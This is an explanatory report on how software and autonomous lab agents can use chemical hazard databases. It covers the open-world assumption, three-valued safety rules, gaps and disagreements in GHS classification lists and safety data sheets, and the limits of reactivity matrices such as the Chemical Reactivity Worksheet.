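The ontology's designers then worked from reports of real incidents. *Modeling Terminology for Chemical Safety* (McEwen, 2017) takes several from PubChem's page on nitric acid. In one, hydrogen telluride ignites with cold concentrated nitric acid, sometimes exploding. The draft model splits this report into substances (hydrogen telluride and nitric acid), conditions (cold and concentrated) and outcomes (ignition and explosion). Other incidents include an operation, such as dripping the acid into a gas. Software should be able to use the model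 to find out, among other things, what happens when two particular substances meet under a particular condition. An agent needs this information before it heats sodium hydride in DMF.

In 2017 the project still had to process more data, refine its template and review the result with safety specialists. Related work to make PubChem's laboratory safety summaries readable by software had also only begun, as the title *(towards the) Semantic annotation of the Laboratory Chemical Safety Summary in PubChem* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) suggests. The model best suited to an agent was therefore still a draft when the label-based systems were already running.

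One reason is the amount of work, since the 35,000 species in OntoSpecies make about 612 million pairs, even without considering a third substance, amounts or temperatures. Stuart also expected that some human judgement would always be needed, because laboratory safety has to deal with unexpected outcomes.

The World Avatar, a knowledge graph, can already record some of the conditions that a hazard depends on. In *From Platform to Knowledge Graph*, Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2023) linked robots in Cambridge and Singapore, which optimised the same reaction together over three days. Their ontologies separate a chemical species from a material with its physical state, and both of these from a particular amount in a particular container. They also store reaction conditions, including temperature. But OntoSpecies attaches hazard statements to the species, so someone would still have to write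 hazards that take the amount and temperature into account.

### What a program makes of a gap

Software can treat a fact missing from a graph as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption).

Suppose a graph holds TNT, DMF and the new intermediate. The graph records TNT as explosive. An assessor has examined DMF and ruled out an explosive hazard, but the graph cannot store negative findings. Nobody has examined the intermediate, which the agent registered this morning when it planned the synthesis.

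OWL (Web Ontology Language), the standard language for ontologies, uses the open-world assumption. If a reasoner (a program that draws conclusions from an ontology) checked whether the intermediate is free of explosive hazard, it would find no statements that prove or disprove the claim, so it would treat the answer as unknown.

Most applications don't use a reasoner for this. They use SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, which can select things by what is missing. A request for every compound with no recorded explosive hazard looks like this, slightly simplified:

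```
SELECT ?compound WHERE {
  ?compound a :Compound .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?compound :hasHazard :Explosive }
}
```

The software lists all three compounds and searches for an explosive hazard on each. It finds one for TNT and removes TNT from the list. It finds none for DMF or the intermediate, so both stay. Nothing in the list distinguishes these two, and an agent that took it as a list of compounds safe to heat would treat the intermediate as if it were as well understood as DMF.

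Pascazio and colleagues published a query with this structure to find alcohols that could serve as solvents alongside propan-2-ol and be easily separated from it by distillation. The boiling-point condition gave 49 candidates. To remove those with a high potential impact on health, they excluded any with a recorded hazard statement about cancer or harm to an unborn child, which left 45. The query correctly removed 2-methoxyethanol, which the drug companies GSK and Sanofi also flag in their solvent guides. But it can't show which of the remaining 45 had been cleared of these hazards and which had no data. Methanol also stayed on the list, because it is poisonous but not in either of the two ways the query covered.

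In the same paper, Pascazio and colleagues report that 35 species in OntoSpecies had the label "alkene", which means a hydrocarbon with a carbon–carbon double bond. When they searched by formula and bond type, they found another 78 alkenes without the label. A closed-world program would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of the alkenes in the graph. The researchers could add the missing labels automatically because a molecule's structure determines whether it is an alkene, but there is no such simple structural test for explosiveness.

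Typing errors make exclusions even more dangerous. Pascazio and colleagues warn that some mistaken queries run normally but return no data. In an ordinary search, an empty result looks odd. But if someone misspells "hasHazard" inside the exclusion, the software finds no hazards, so it removes nothing, not even TNT.

### Recording the assessment

The repair is to store the assessment as an item in its own right, with a status, a source and a date. The entries below are invented:

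| Compound | Status for explosive hazard | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNT | Classified | National authority | 2019 |
| DMF | Assessed and not classified | National authority | 2021 |
| Intermediate | Not assessed | Agent's own log | Today |

The new query selects compounds by what is present:

```
SELECT ?compound WHERE {
  ?assessment :concerns ?compound ;
              :hazard   :Explosive ;
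              :status   :AssessedNotClassified ;
              :source   ?source ;
              :date     ?date .
}
```

The query returns only DMF. If the agent forgets to log the intermediate, the query still excludes it because no record clears it. A misspelled relation now produces an empty list, which stops the work instead of letting everything through.

A laboratory can use the source and date of each finding to accept only assessors it trusts and to identify findings that predate a change in the criteria. OntoSpecies already links identifiers and properties to their sources, and for each property taken from PubChem it also stores the date its software acquired the value. That date can't replace the date of the assessment, because a program may copy a finding twenty years after it was made.

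Sources can also disagree. The new query would return a compound that one source cleared even if another classified it as explosive, so it must also require that no accepted source classifies the compound as explosive. Vrijens kept such disagreements visible in a prototype toxicology graph by storing differing opinions as named graphs, which are labelled groups of triples, so that each opinion stays attached to its source.

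### True, false and unknown

A safety rule can use these records directly if it works with three values. For the rule against heating self-reactive substances, "classified" becomes true, "assessed and not classified" becomes false, and "not assessed" becomes unknown. The program first combines the values for everything in the vessel:

V = S₁ OR S₂ OR S₃

V is true if any of the substances is self-reactive, and false only if an assessor has cleared all of them. Otherwise it is unknown. Sodium hydride and DMF are both false, according to the Japanese government's records, and the intermediate is unknown, so V is unknown. The program then combines V with the temperature:

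| Self-reactive substance present (V) | Planned temperature above the limit | Rule forbids the step |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True or false | False |
| Unknown | True | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | False |

Suppose the limit is 40 °C. If the agent plans to work at 25 °C, the rule allows the step whether or not the intermediate is self-reactive, because even a self-reactive substance would be below the limit. This is sound only if 40 °C is safe for the most hazardous member of the class. If the agent plans to heat the flask to 80 °C, the result is unknown, and the laboratory needs a policy for that case. The third value therefore interrupts work with new compounds only where the missing fact could change the answer.

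Programmers can easily lose the third value by accident. In Python, `None` is a common way to write a missing value, and `not None` is true, so the test "if not explosive, proceed" lets an unassessed compound through. SQL, the usual database language, has an unknown value, but a search for rows where "explosive" is true leaves out the unknown ones. If a laboratory uses that search to build its list of forbidden compounds, the list will not include the new intermediate.

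Even with three values, a rule about single substances does not catch the hazard of sodium hydride in DMF. That takes a second rule, which gives each pair of substances a status. Sodium hydride with DMF is marked true, based on the evidence that Sheng and Yang collected, and the intermediate is marked unknown with either of them. The rule joins the statuses with OR, so one true and two unknowns give true, and the program can forbid the heating before anyone studies the intermediate.

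### What validation can check

This depends on people and programs filling in the status field, which SHACL can enforce. A shape can require every compound to have exactly one assessment status per hazard and source, chosen from a fixed list of three values. It can also require every assessment to have a date. The status requirement has to apply to the compound, because a shape that covers only assessment records won't detect a compound that has no record.

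*Chemical Species Ontology for Data Integration and Knowledge Discovery*, the journal version of the OntoSpecies paper, reports a SHACL check of the imported data. Lu and colleagues also validate the data their software extracts from data sheets, some of which are scans. But if the software misreads H226 as H225, the record still passes validation because it contains a real hazard code in the right field.

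An error of this kind turned up in OntoSpecies. PubChem listed five boiling points for the solvent methyl acetate. Four were about 57 °C and one was 535.70 °C, probably a typing error. A shape that requires a number and a proper unit accepts all five. Pascazio and colleagues found the bad value by comparing the entries with one another, and traced it to its source through the stored provenance. Comparison works when there are several independent values, but it would miss a hazard code that one supplier entered wrongly and ten databases copied, because the copies would all agree.

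### Which chemical does the record describe?

Software can pick an accurate record for the wrong chemical when chemicals with different hazards share an everyday name. Salts of the same acid, for example, can have different hazards. Sodium azide is mainly a poison, while lead azide is a detonator explosive, yet of the two, ChEBI assigns the explosive role only to sodium azide. Water in the crystal can also change the hazard class. Transport rules class dry 1-hydroxybenzotriazole, a common reagent for joining amino acids, as an explosive and its monohydrate as a flammable solid.

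Isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement, can differ just as much. Diazomethane, a gas notorious for exploding, and cyanamide, a solid that industry makes in bulk, both have the formula CH₂N₂. OntoSpecies labels each species with its molecular formula, so a program that searched by label would confuse the two. It should instead search by a structural identifier such as the InChI, a standard line of text that encodes how the atoms connect. An InChI can distinguish isomers, salts and hydrates, as long as whoever entered the record drew the right structure.

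However, a structural identifier doesn't specify concentration or particle size. Aluminium foil and aluminium nanoparticles have the same identifier, but the foil is safe in a kitchen, while the nanoparticles can catch fire in air. Sodium hydride usually comes as a 60% dispersion in mineral oil, which is easier to handle safely than the dry powder. In a comment on Stuart's article, the chemistry teacher Bob Belford described students who looked up first aid for swallowed potassium permanganate. The data sheets for the solid and for a solution contained opposite advice about vomiting. Belford's class used the solution, but he was advised that the law required him to keep the sheet for the solid because that was what he had bought.

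Because of these differences, a warning about a related salt, hydrate or concentration is a good reason for an agent to pause, but a finding of "assessed and not classified" should count only for the exact form that was assessed. In the planned synthesis, sodium hydride turns the starting molecule into its sodium salt, so such a finding for the starting molecule would not apply to the salt that the agent is about to heat.

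## How complete are the hazard lists, and do they agree?

Matching an agent's compound to the right database entry helps only if someone has assessed that compound. It also matters whether another assessor would have assigned the same hazard codes. Regulators and researchers have measured both coverage and agreement, though often in different units.

### How many substances have a record

CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that assigns registry numbers to chemicals, lists more than 290 million substances from the scientific literature and other sources. Most have never been on sale, and national inventories give some idea of how many have. Japan's list of chemicals produced, imported and used in the country had 73,381 items in February 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Japan Existing and New Chemical Substances Inventory (ENCS)*.

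The EU inventory, to which suppliers send their classifications, had data on about 350,000 substances in May 2025, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Available in ECHA CHEM* (2025). It held about seven million classifications from companies and just over 4,400 harmonised ones, set by the authorities. The CAS registry has roughly 830 substances for every one in the inventory, and 66,000 for every harmonised classification. These ratios are approximate because the lists count different things. For example, one entry in the EU inventory can be a petroleum fraction made up of hundreds of compounds.

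*PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PubChem contains 119 million compounds. A 2016 PubChem presentation reported GHS data for 5,130 compounds, 3,263 of them from the EU's CLP Regulation. PubChem has since added suppliers' notifications from the EU inventory, so the number should now be much higher. But even if PubChem had GHS data for all 350,000 substances in that inventory, they would be only about 0.3% of its compounds.

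The official lists grow slowly. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) reports that the EU inventory grew from 170,000 to 360,000 substances, while the authorities added or revised 202 harmonised entries in five years. At about 40 entries a year, giving every substance in the inventory a harmonised classification would take more than 8,000 years. Japan's government classified 142 substances in fiscal year 2025, but 83 of those were revisions (ChemRadar, 2026).

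### Flammability has better coverage than cancer

A safety rule about a hazard needs an assessment of that hazard, but a compound can be assessed for fire hazard and not for cancer hazard. This is partly because REACH, the EU's chemical registration law, requires more data from companies that make or import larger amounts of a substance. The requirements are cumulative, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* from HSE, the British regulator that runs the UK's version of REACH.

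From one tonne a year, a company normally has to supply basic data such as the flash point and the toxicity of a single swallowed dose. A screening test for effects on reproduction becomes standard at 10 tonnes, and a fuller study of harm to the unborn at 100 tonnes. A cancer study is standard only from 1,000 tonnes, and only under certain conditions.

Suppose a company sells five tonnes a year of a new solvent with a flash point of 15 °C, and the solvent's record contains only the flammability code H225. That code is enough to apply a rule about flammable liquids, but not one about substances that harm the unborn. A code for that harm could easily be missing because nobody has tested for it.

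The harmonised list has the opposite bias, because the authorities concentrate on hazards such as cancer and usually leave suppliers to classify flammability. An agent that relied on it alone would therefore have better information about long-term health hazards than about fire risks.

### Why the gaps follow trade

Most of the legal duties begin when a company puts a chemical on the market. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that if a substance needs registration, its classification goes into the EU inventory whether or not it is hazardous. If the substance is exempt from registration, for example because the company handles less than a tonne a year, the company has to notify the inventory only if the substance is hazardous. An intermediate that an agent makes and uses up in the same laboratory never reaches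 the market, so nobody has to notify the inventory about it.

Chemicals with a long history of trade also receive more notifications. Atlason (2013) reported in *Classification and Labelling Inventory*, an ECHA presentation, that substances from the EU's older official lists made up 33% of the public inventory but had 70% of the notifications. That works out to about 110 notifications for each of these substances and about 23 for each of the others.

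The cost of testing also affects how complete the lists are. A laboratory can measure a flash point in about an hour, while a standard cancer study in rats takes two years. Classification doesn't require anyone to pay for the longer study. Any duty to produce new data comes from REACH, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2022 proposal for revising CLP notes.

Companies can be slow to add data even when new studies appear. For ECHA's *A study to gather insights on the drivers, barriers, costs and benefits* (2017), consultants surveyed and interviewed companies that had registered chemicals. Most respondents (68%) had no system for noticing new data that might call for an update. Many saw registration as the end of the process, and some thought updating cost far more than it was worth. According to CIRS Group, ECHA had also checked only 34.5% of substances registered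 above 100 tonnes, and many of the files had substantial failings.

Some gaps come from the classification criteria themselves. Antibody-drug conjugates are cancer drugs that carry a highly toxic payload to a tumour. Two consultants write in *Poster Abstracts* (2025), from the chemical hazard communication society SCHC, that the available data often suggest these drugs may not count as hazardous under the GHS, although the payload alone often does. A laboratory that makes potent drug candidates can therefore have a substance that is not classified as hazardous but that its staff should not touch.

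### Suppliers disagree in the EU inventory

Suppliers of the same substance are legally expected to make every effort to agree on one classification. By 2013, ECHA had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, and Atlason reported that about 25% of the substances had more than one notified classification.

That figure probably understates how often suppliers disagree, because it includes substances with only one notifier, which can't have conflicting entries. The inventory has also nearly tripled since then. More recently, DGUV stated that "most substances" now have numerous different classifications, but it gave no percentage.

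The European Commission's 2022 memorandum refers to "almost 60% of companies having multiple notified classifications for a single substance". This is a share of companies, not of substances with conflicting entries. A company that handles 200 substances might need only one conflicting entry to be included in the 60%. The figure comes from the 2017 study for ECHA, which relied on a questionnaire and interviews, so it also depends on which companies replied. The memorandum also says that the inventory has "a high number of erroneous or obsolete classifications", but doesn't give the number.

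A program reading PubChem can mistake these conflicts for agreement. *PubChem GHS information update* (Stuart, 2017), a message to other chemical safety specialists, gives the example of phthalocyanine green, a common pigment. Of 888 companies, 865 reported that it met none of the hazard criteria, and the other 23 gave hazard codes. PubChem listed the codes with percentages, including 100% for H319 (serious eye irritation). But the percentages were shares of the 23 companies, so only 2.6% of all the companies had reported eye irritation. A program that extracted "H319 (100%)" would wrongly record that all of them had.

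PubChem also showed only hazard codes above 10%. If all 888 companies had given hazard codes, PubChem would have left out a cancer warning given by 80 of them (9%).

The reports from the 888 companies contained only six distinct notifications, and companies that register a substance together often share one classification. The 865 companies therefore did not make 865 independent assessments, and a large majority may reflect one company's interpretation of the data.

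### Governments disagree about the same chemicals

Official lists avoid some of these problems, because government experts write them. Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar (2020), in *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System*, compared the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand for cancer, genetic mutation and reproductive toxicity. The lists ranged from 229 chemicals in Malaysia to about 5,000 in New Zealand. They used the Malaysian list as the reference and compared 147 chemicals. The table shows how many countries, including Malaysia, had the same result for each chemical.

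| Hazard | All four agree | Three agree | Two agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 77 (54%) | 43 | 23 | 143 |
| Genetic mutation | 96 (66%) | 36 | 14 | 146 |
| Reproductive toxicity | 53 (37%) | 66 | 26 | 145 |

Several choices in the method make agreement look higher than it was. The totals leave out the few chemicals whose Malaysian classification matched none of the others. For cancer, these were four chemicals, including formaldehyde and tetrahydrofuran, a common laboratory solvent. Including them lowers full agreement on cancer from 54% to 52%. Yazid and colleagues also merged Categories 1A and 1B, which separate known from presumed human hazards, and counted a shared "not classified" as agreement.

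Malaysia's results matched the EU's for at least 98% of the chemicals in each class, and Yazid and colleagues suggest that Malaysia may have drawn on other countries' lists. If so, the comparison has closer to three independent sources than four.

However, when a country's list did not include a chemical, Yazid and colleagues kept it in the comparison and assumed that the country had not classified it yet. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore missing coverage. The countries' documents did not give reasons for their classifications, so nobody could fully separate missing coverage from actual disagreement.

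Reproductive toxicity had the lowest agreement, and much of the disagreement came from Japan. For 52 of the 92 chemicals without full agreement, Malaysia, the EU and New Zealand had the same result and only Japan differed. An agent using Japanese records, as in the sodium hydride example, could therefore apply a different rule about reproductive hazards from one using European records, even though Japan and the EU both follow the GHS.

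### Safety data sheets miss hazards that regulators have found

A harmonised classification is binding throughout the EU, so suppliers' data sheets should include it. Lee, Povey and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Inconsistent health hazard information across safety data sheets*. They collected the sheets for 473 cleaning products that the National Health Service in England and Wales could order, and extracted the hazard codes for 229 ingredients. For each code, they counted the ingredients that had it on at least one sheet, then checked whether those ingredients had it on every sheet that listed them.

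| Hazard statement | On at least one sheet | On every sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy or asthma if inhaled (H334) | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Allergic skin reaction (H317) | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Skin irritation (H315) | 89 | 70 (79%) |
| Harmful if swallowed (H302) | 88 | 64 (73%) |
| Serious eye damage (H318) | 92 | 63 (68%) |
| Serious eye irritation (H319) | 77 | 51 (66%) |
| Respiratory irritation (H335) | 25 | 14 (56%) |

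An ingredient that appears on only one sheet counts as consistent here, so these percentages overstate how consistent the sheets are. In another part of the study, Lee and colleagues counted only ingredients that appeared on more than one sheet. Of the 165 ingredients without a harmonised classification, 109 met that condition, and 31 of those (28%) had differing sets of codes. Dividing by all 165 would have given 19%.

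Sixty-four ingredients had a harmonised classification, which provided an official standard for checking the sheets. For 25 of them (39%), at least one sheet omitted a required code. Seven of the 11 sheets for products with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, had such an omission. No sheet gave the respiratory irritation code for three substances whose harmonised classification includes it. One of the three was glutaraldehyde, a disinfectant, although its sheets did warn of allergy or asthma, so a reader would still have known not to inhale it.

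Official inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% broke the rules, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024). Some of those sheets may have had correct hazard codes, because a sheet could also fail for missing information that the rules had only recently begun to require. SDS Manager's *1 in 3 EU Safety Data Sheets Failed ECHA's Compliance Check* reports that 21% had incorrect or implausible data in key sections, including those on hazards and ingredients, and that 35% had wrong or missing values of certain kinds, such as the acute toxicity estimates used in the mixture formula.

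These percentages may not hold for the whole market. In an earlier round of inspections, inspectors chose companies and substances relevant to the project and did not try to represent the market, according to ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018). The Manchester study covers only cleaning products, and its sheets date from 2019 and 2021. Laboratory suppliers may do better or worse.

### When is a difference a mistake?

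Two suppliers can classify the same substance differently and both be right, because one may sell a purer grade, or sell as a powder what the other sells as a lump. ECHA's *Regulatory context for harmonised classification* (2025) adds that suppliers classify from the data available, which can also lead to different results. Atlason accepts impurities and physical form as legitimate reasons for differences but reports that errors, such as a wrong hazard statement, were also common.

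It can be hard to tell whether a data sheet is incomplete. Lee and colleagues found two data sheets for cleaning products that listed hydrochloric acid, and counted both as incomplete because they lacked a harmonised code, probably H331, "Toxic if inhaled". The EU list gives H331 to hydrogen chloride gas, but its separate entry for the gas dissolved in water does not include that code. Many databases use the same CAS number for both forms. If the cleaning products contained the solution, as seems likely, the sheets may have been right to omit H331.

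Codes can also differ because the GHS has changed. PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* marks several codes for explosives as obsolete but still in use, including H201, "Explosive; mass explosion hazard". New records can use H209, "Explosive", instead. An old record and a new one for TNT could therefore have different codes for the same danger. A rule that blocks only chemicals with H209 would miss TNT if the agent used the old record.

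DGUV warns that readers normally can't work out the reason for a discrepancy from the EU inventory, and that ECHA does not verify the entries. The public version in 2013 left out the notifiers' names and the composition of what they sold, including impurities. DGUV recommends checking other sources, such as ECHA's database of registered substances, which shows the basis for each classification.

Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026) reports that the inventory would start including notifiers' names in July 2026, except where companies had won confidentiality. An agent's operators could then look for the notification from the company that made their bottle. The revised rules also provide for publishing the date each notification was last updated, according to Ricardo's *ECHA C&L notification change*. The consultancy attributes many of the old and incorrect entries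 to companies not updating them as required. A reader could explain many conflicts using the name, the date and the supplier's stated reason for differing from the most severe classification. Checking whether that reason is true would still require the underlying data.

### What a blank means in each source

A missing hazard code can mean different things in a data sheet, an inventory and an official list. The table matches common types of blank entry to the three assessment statuses.

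| Blank | Possible explanation | Status for that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| "Not classified" on a data sheet | The data are below the threshold, or in a category the country has not adopted | Assessed and not classified, if the sheet gives data |
| "No data available" on a data sheet | The supplier found no data | Not assessed |
| Ingredient missing from a data sheet | The product contains too little of it for the supplier to have to list it | Impossible to tell |
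| No code for the hazard in a harmonised entry | The authorities may have considered only other hazards | Not assessed, unless the committee's opinion covers it |
| No code for the hazard in a supplier's notification | The supplier's stated reason may be missing, inconclusive or reassuring data | Depends on the reason |
| Substance missing from the EU inventory | Nobody sells it in the EU, or a small supplier judged it harmless | Impossible to tell |

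Lee and colleagues explain that the limit for listing an ingredient is 0.1% or 1%, depending on the hazard. A supplier can also leave out a code by mistake, and the blank looks the same as a correct one. Squelch and Sumner, of the testing company UL, have a data sheet checklist with an item on whether the section on environmental effects explains any lack of data. An agent's software could look for an explanation in every section and treat an unexplained blank as "not assessed".

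Authorities have not necessarily ruled out a hazard that is missing from a harmonised entry, though the list's high standing makes it easy to assume they have. A solvent whose entry contains only a cancer code may also be flammable. The supplier still has to classify the remaining hazards, and those codes will be on the data sheet and in the inventory.

In 2013, a substance could be missing from the public inventory because its suppliers considered it harmless. According to Atlason, the public version covered about 90% of notified substances. It included every substance that anyone had notified as hazardous, but substances with no hazard class only if they were on the EU's official lists. A search for any of the others would have returned nothing, as would a search for a compound that nobody had ever made.

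A search can also miss a substance that is on a hazard list. Many programs look up chemicals by CAS number, but a significant number of substances in the CLP list have none. Pharos, a public database of chemical hazards, includes mainly substances with CAS numbers, so it leaves out many of these. An agent that searched only Pharos could wrongly conclude that the law does not classify them.

### What this means for an agent with one source

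Lee and colleagues found 52 data sheets that listed isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, as an ingredient, and six of them lacked a harmonised code. An agent that took the solvent's hazards from one of these sheets, chosen at random, would have about a 12% chance of missing a code. If it read two of the sheets and kept every code on either, the chance that both lacked a code would be about 1%.

This improvement depends on the two sheets being independent. All six defective sheets came from two of the 14 companies, so a second sheet from the same company would be much less useful than one from a different company. For glutaraldehyde, one company wrote all seven sheets, and every one lacked a harmonised code. Checking the other six sheets would not have revealed the missing code, but checking the harmonised list would have.

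However, keeping every code from every source can make the agent too cautious. For phthalocyanine green, it would adopt an eye irritation warning that 23 companies reported and 865 others did not. That may only lead to an unnecessary pair of goggles, but with hazards such as explosiveness or cancer, a typing error could stop experiments. The agent therefore needs to store the source of each code along with the code, so that a person can review the conflict.

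Checking more sources also doesn't help when a compound is in none of them. If the agent looks up the intermediate in the sodium hydride reaction in the Japanese, European and American lists, it will find no entry in any of them. The missing entries mean only that the lists contain no assessment of the compound, though they may look like agreement that it is safe.

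## Can reactivity databases say what must not be mixed?

Even a complete hazard record for every chemical would leave out much of what happens when two of them mix. On 4 June 1999, a truck driver delivered sodium hydrosulfide solution to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan. The night supervisor had previously received only one product on that shift, a solution the staff called pickle acid, so he sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The tank held ferrous sulfate, which reacted with the sodium hydrosulfide to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that killed the driver.

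The case comes from *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board. The NFPA had rated neither chemical for instability, and neither was on the government's list of highly hazardous chemicals.

### Why a hazard class cannot describe a pair

A hazard class describes a single substance, but software can use classes to identify some dangerous pairs. For example, it can apply the rule "keep oxidisers away from flammable liquids" knowing only the class of each chemical. The EU also has a few extra codes that name what a substance reacts dangerously with, such as EUH031, "Contact with acids liberates toxic gas", which is the kind of warning the supervisor in Michigan needed.

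This approach fails for sodium hydride. Chemists routinely use it in tetrahydrofuran (THF), a solvent that catches fire even more easily than DMF. A rule that kept sodium hydride away from flammable liquids would block both solvents. DMF's other codes concern only human health, so they can't be used to identify DMF as the more dangerous solvent to combine with sodium hydride.

### 100 reagents, 4,950 pairs

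Testing every combination of a laboratory's reagents to list the dangerous ones would take too long. Among n chemicals there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 100 reagents make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and varying the temperature or the amounts would add more tests. If one thermal stability test takes ten hours, one instrument running continuously would need more than five years for the pairs and more than 184 years for the triples.

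An agent that checks one planned reaction has far fewer combinations to consider. Five substances in a flask make ten pairs and ten triples. A waste bottle is harder to check because it collects leftovers from many experiments. Twelve substances make 66 pairs and 220 triples.

Analysts can assess the pairings among about 100 chemicals if they reason from chemical families instead of testing. For the Federal Railroad Administration's *Hazardous Materials Car Placement in a Train Consist* (1992), analysts took the 101 hazardous materials moved in the largest volumes, added fuming nitric acid, and judged 1,210 of the 5,151 possible pairs (23%) incompatible. Acids and caustics accounted for many of the incompatible pairs.

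### How the Reactivity Worksheet works

The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program, and CAMEO Chemicals, a US government website, also rely on chemical families, which they call reactive groups. Both treat the chemicals in a group, such as strong oxidising agents, as behaving alike.

The method is older than both tools. In 1980, California health officials prepared a hazardous waste manual for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with a chart showing what could happen if members of 41 groups mixed. They assigned about 1,650 substances to the groups, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Development History*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which helps respond to chemical spills, later turned the chart into software and added chemicals and groups. Users downloaded the third version more than 200,000 times in three years, according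 to *Expanded Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW4) for determining chemical compatibility*.

Johnson and Farr's *CRW 2.0* describes how the second version of the software produces a warning from two chemical names. If someone enters hydrochloric acid and potassium permanganate, the software first finds their reactive groups, non-oxidising acids and oxidising agents. It then looks up that pair of groups in a matrix and displays the hazards stored there. The supporting notes for this pair describe the release of toxic chlorine gas and a possible explosion.

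Some chemicals belong to several groups. Acrolein is both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon, and hydroxylamine is both an amine and a strong base, so checking one against the other takes four lookups. If the user enters more than two chemicals, the software repeats the process for every pair.

Grouping leaves far fewer pairs to assess. The second version had about 6,000 chemicals, which form roughly 18 million pairs. Its 43 groups form only 903 pairs, plus 43 entries for mixing chemicals within the same group.

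CAMEO Chemicals' *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* now lists 68 reactive groups, including "Not Chemically Reactive" and "Insufficient Information for Classification". The database so distinguishes unreactive chemicals from those with too little information to classify, while many hazard lists would leave both blank.

If a chemical isn't in the database, the user can enter its reactive group instead and still get predictions. A chemist, or a program that recognises the reactive parts of a molecule, could do this for the new intermediate in the sodium hydride reaction. The predictions would cover how the intermediate might react with other chemicals in the flask, but not whether it decomposes by itself when heated.

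### What the matrix leaves out

Johnson and Farr based the second version's documentation entirely on published literature. For each group they chose four to ten representative compounds, favouring small molecules because these often react fastest. They then searched for hazardous reactions between each representative and any other single compound. Two documented reactions were usually enough to mark a whole pair of groups as hazardous.

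The search had limits, and an agent can easily work outside them:

| Limit in version 2 | What an agent might do | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Two chemicals at a time | Put five in one flask | Missed hazard |
| No catalysts | Add a metal catalyst | Missed hazard |
| Below 100 °C | Heat to 120 °C | Missed hazard |
| Below 3 atmospheres | Heat a sealed vial | Missed hazard |
| Concentrated solutions or pure materials | Use a dilute solution | False alarm |

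NOAA repeats the limits on pairs and catalysts in its description of the Worksheet. The limit on pairs matters for sodium hydride because CAMEO Chemicals' *Sodium Hydride* mentions two explosions in reactions that also contained diethyl succinate and ethyl trifluoroacetate. A matrix can store a warning about sodium hydride with either of these, but it cannot record a hazard that requires all three.

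The groups listed for a material can also be incomplete. According to AIChE, until a correction in March 2009, 188 Worksheet records for solutions and other wet materials did not include water among their groups. Someone who checked sodium hydride against one of those solutions might have received no warning about its best-known hazard, its reaction with water.

A result of "no hazard" means that nobody found a relevant reaction among the representative compounds under mild conditions. How reliable that result is depends on how much chemists have published about the groups involved. Johnson and Farr had citations for more than 80% of the known interactions of alcohols and ethers with other groups, but for fewer than 40% of the known interactions involving cyanides and isocyanates.

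Warnings are also unreliable. Johnson and Farr expected a high rate of false alarms, because a few hazardous reactions between members of two groups are enough to put a warning on the whole pair of groups. They also kept older warnings that had no citation unless they found a compelling reason to remove them. Of the 540 pairs of groups with at least one hazard, 297 (55%) had a citation for at least one of the hazards.

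False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent that does synthesis than for a storeroom, where people can move the bottles apart, because the agent's job is to mix chemicals that react. If pairs of laboratory reagents were flagged as often as the rail cargoes were, and at random, about 93% of five-chemical mixtures would contain at least one flagged pair. This estimate is rough because real reagents aren't flagged at random, but an agent that stopped at every warning would probably finish few reactions. In a discussion that Vaidya (2022) joined on a chemical safety mailing list, Melinda Box called CAMEO and Bretherick's, a well-known handbook, "very unhelpful" for evaluating research.

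US shipping law deals with both kinds of error by allowing exceptions. The Coast Guard's rules for bulk cargoes, reproduced by CustomsMobile, are based on a chart of compatible groups. Officials can approve exceptions case by case, both for pairs the chart shows as incompatible and for pairs it shows as compatible. A laboratory could do the same by keeping its own list of specific pairs that overrides the matrix, with the evidence for each.

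### Handbooks, incident reports and data sheets

*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* is a good source of evidence for such a list. Johnson and Farr describe it as an annotated bibliography of hazardous reactions and accidents in industry and laboratories. It can record that one compound exploded with another, whereas the Worksheet would generalise to both compounds' families. It was also the main source for the Worksheet's documentation, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

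Bretherick's is harder for software to use because its details are in prose. An entry may describe the solvent, the temperature and the order of addition, and a program has to extract these details before comparing them with a plan. The Worksheet's predictions are much easier to use. AIChE provides a way to move its compatibility charts into Excel, and CAMEO Chemicals can export them from most of its formats. But the notes behind the predictions are also prose, and they often give temperatures as ranges, such as "slightly above ambient" for 36 to 50 °C.

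Even simple database fields need checking. CAMEO Chemicals' entry *N,N-Dimethylformamide* gives DMF's flash point as 136 °F (58 °C) in its general description and 153 °F (67 °C) under physical properties. The higher figure would put DMF in a milder GHS flammability category.

The Pistoia Alliance's Chemical Safety Library collects reports of hazardous reactions directly from chemists, including incidents that would never appear in a journal. The Alliance is an association of drug companies and their suppliers. Nitsche (2019), a consultant for the Alliance, assured contributors that their names and institutions would not appear in the public database. Anonymity should encourage people to report accidents, but it also prevents readers from asking the laboratory for missing details, such as the temperature. Software can match the reagents in a report against those in a plan, but it can't calculate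 how often the combination goes wrong because nobody reports the uneventful runs.

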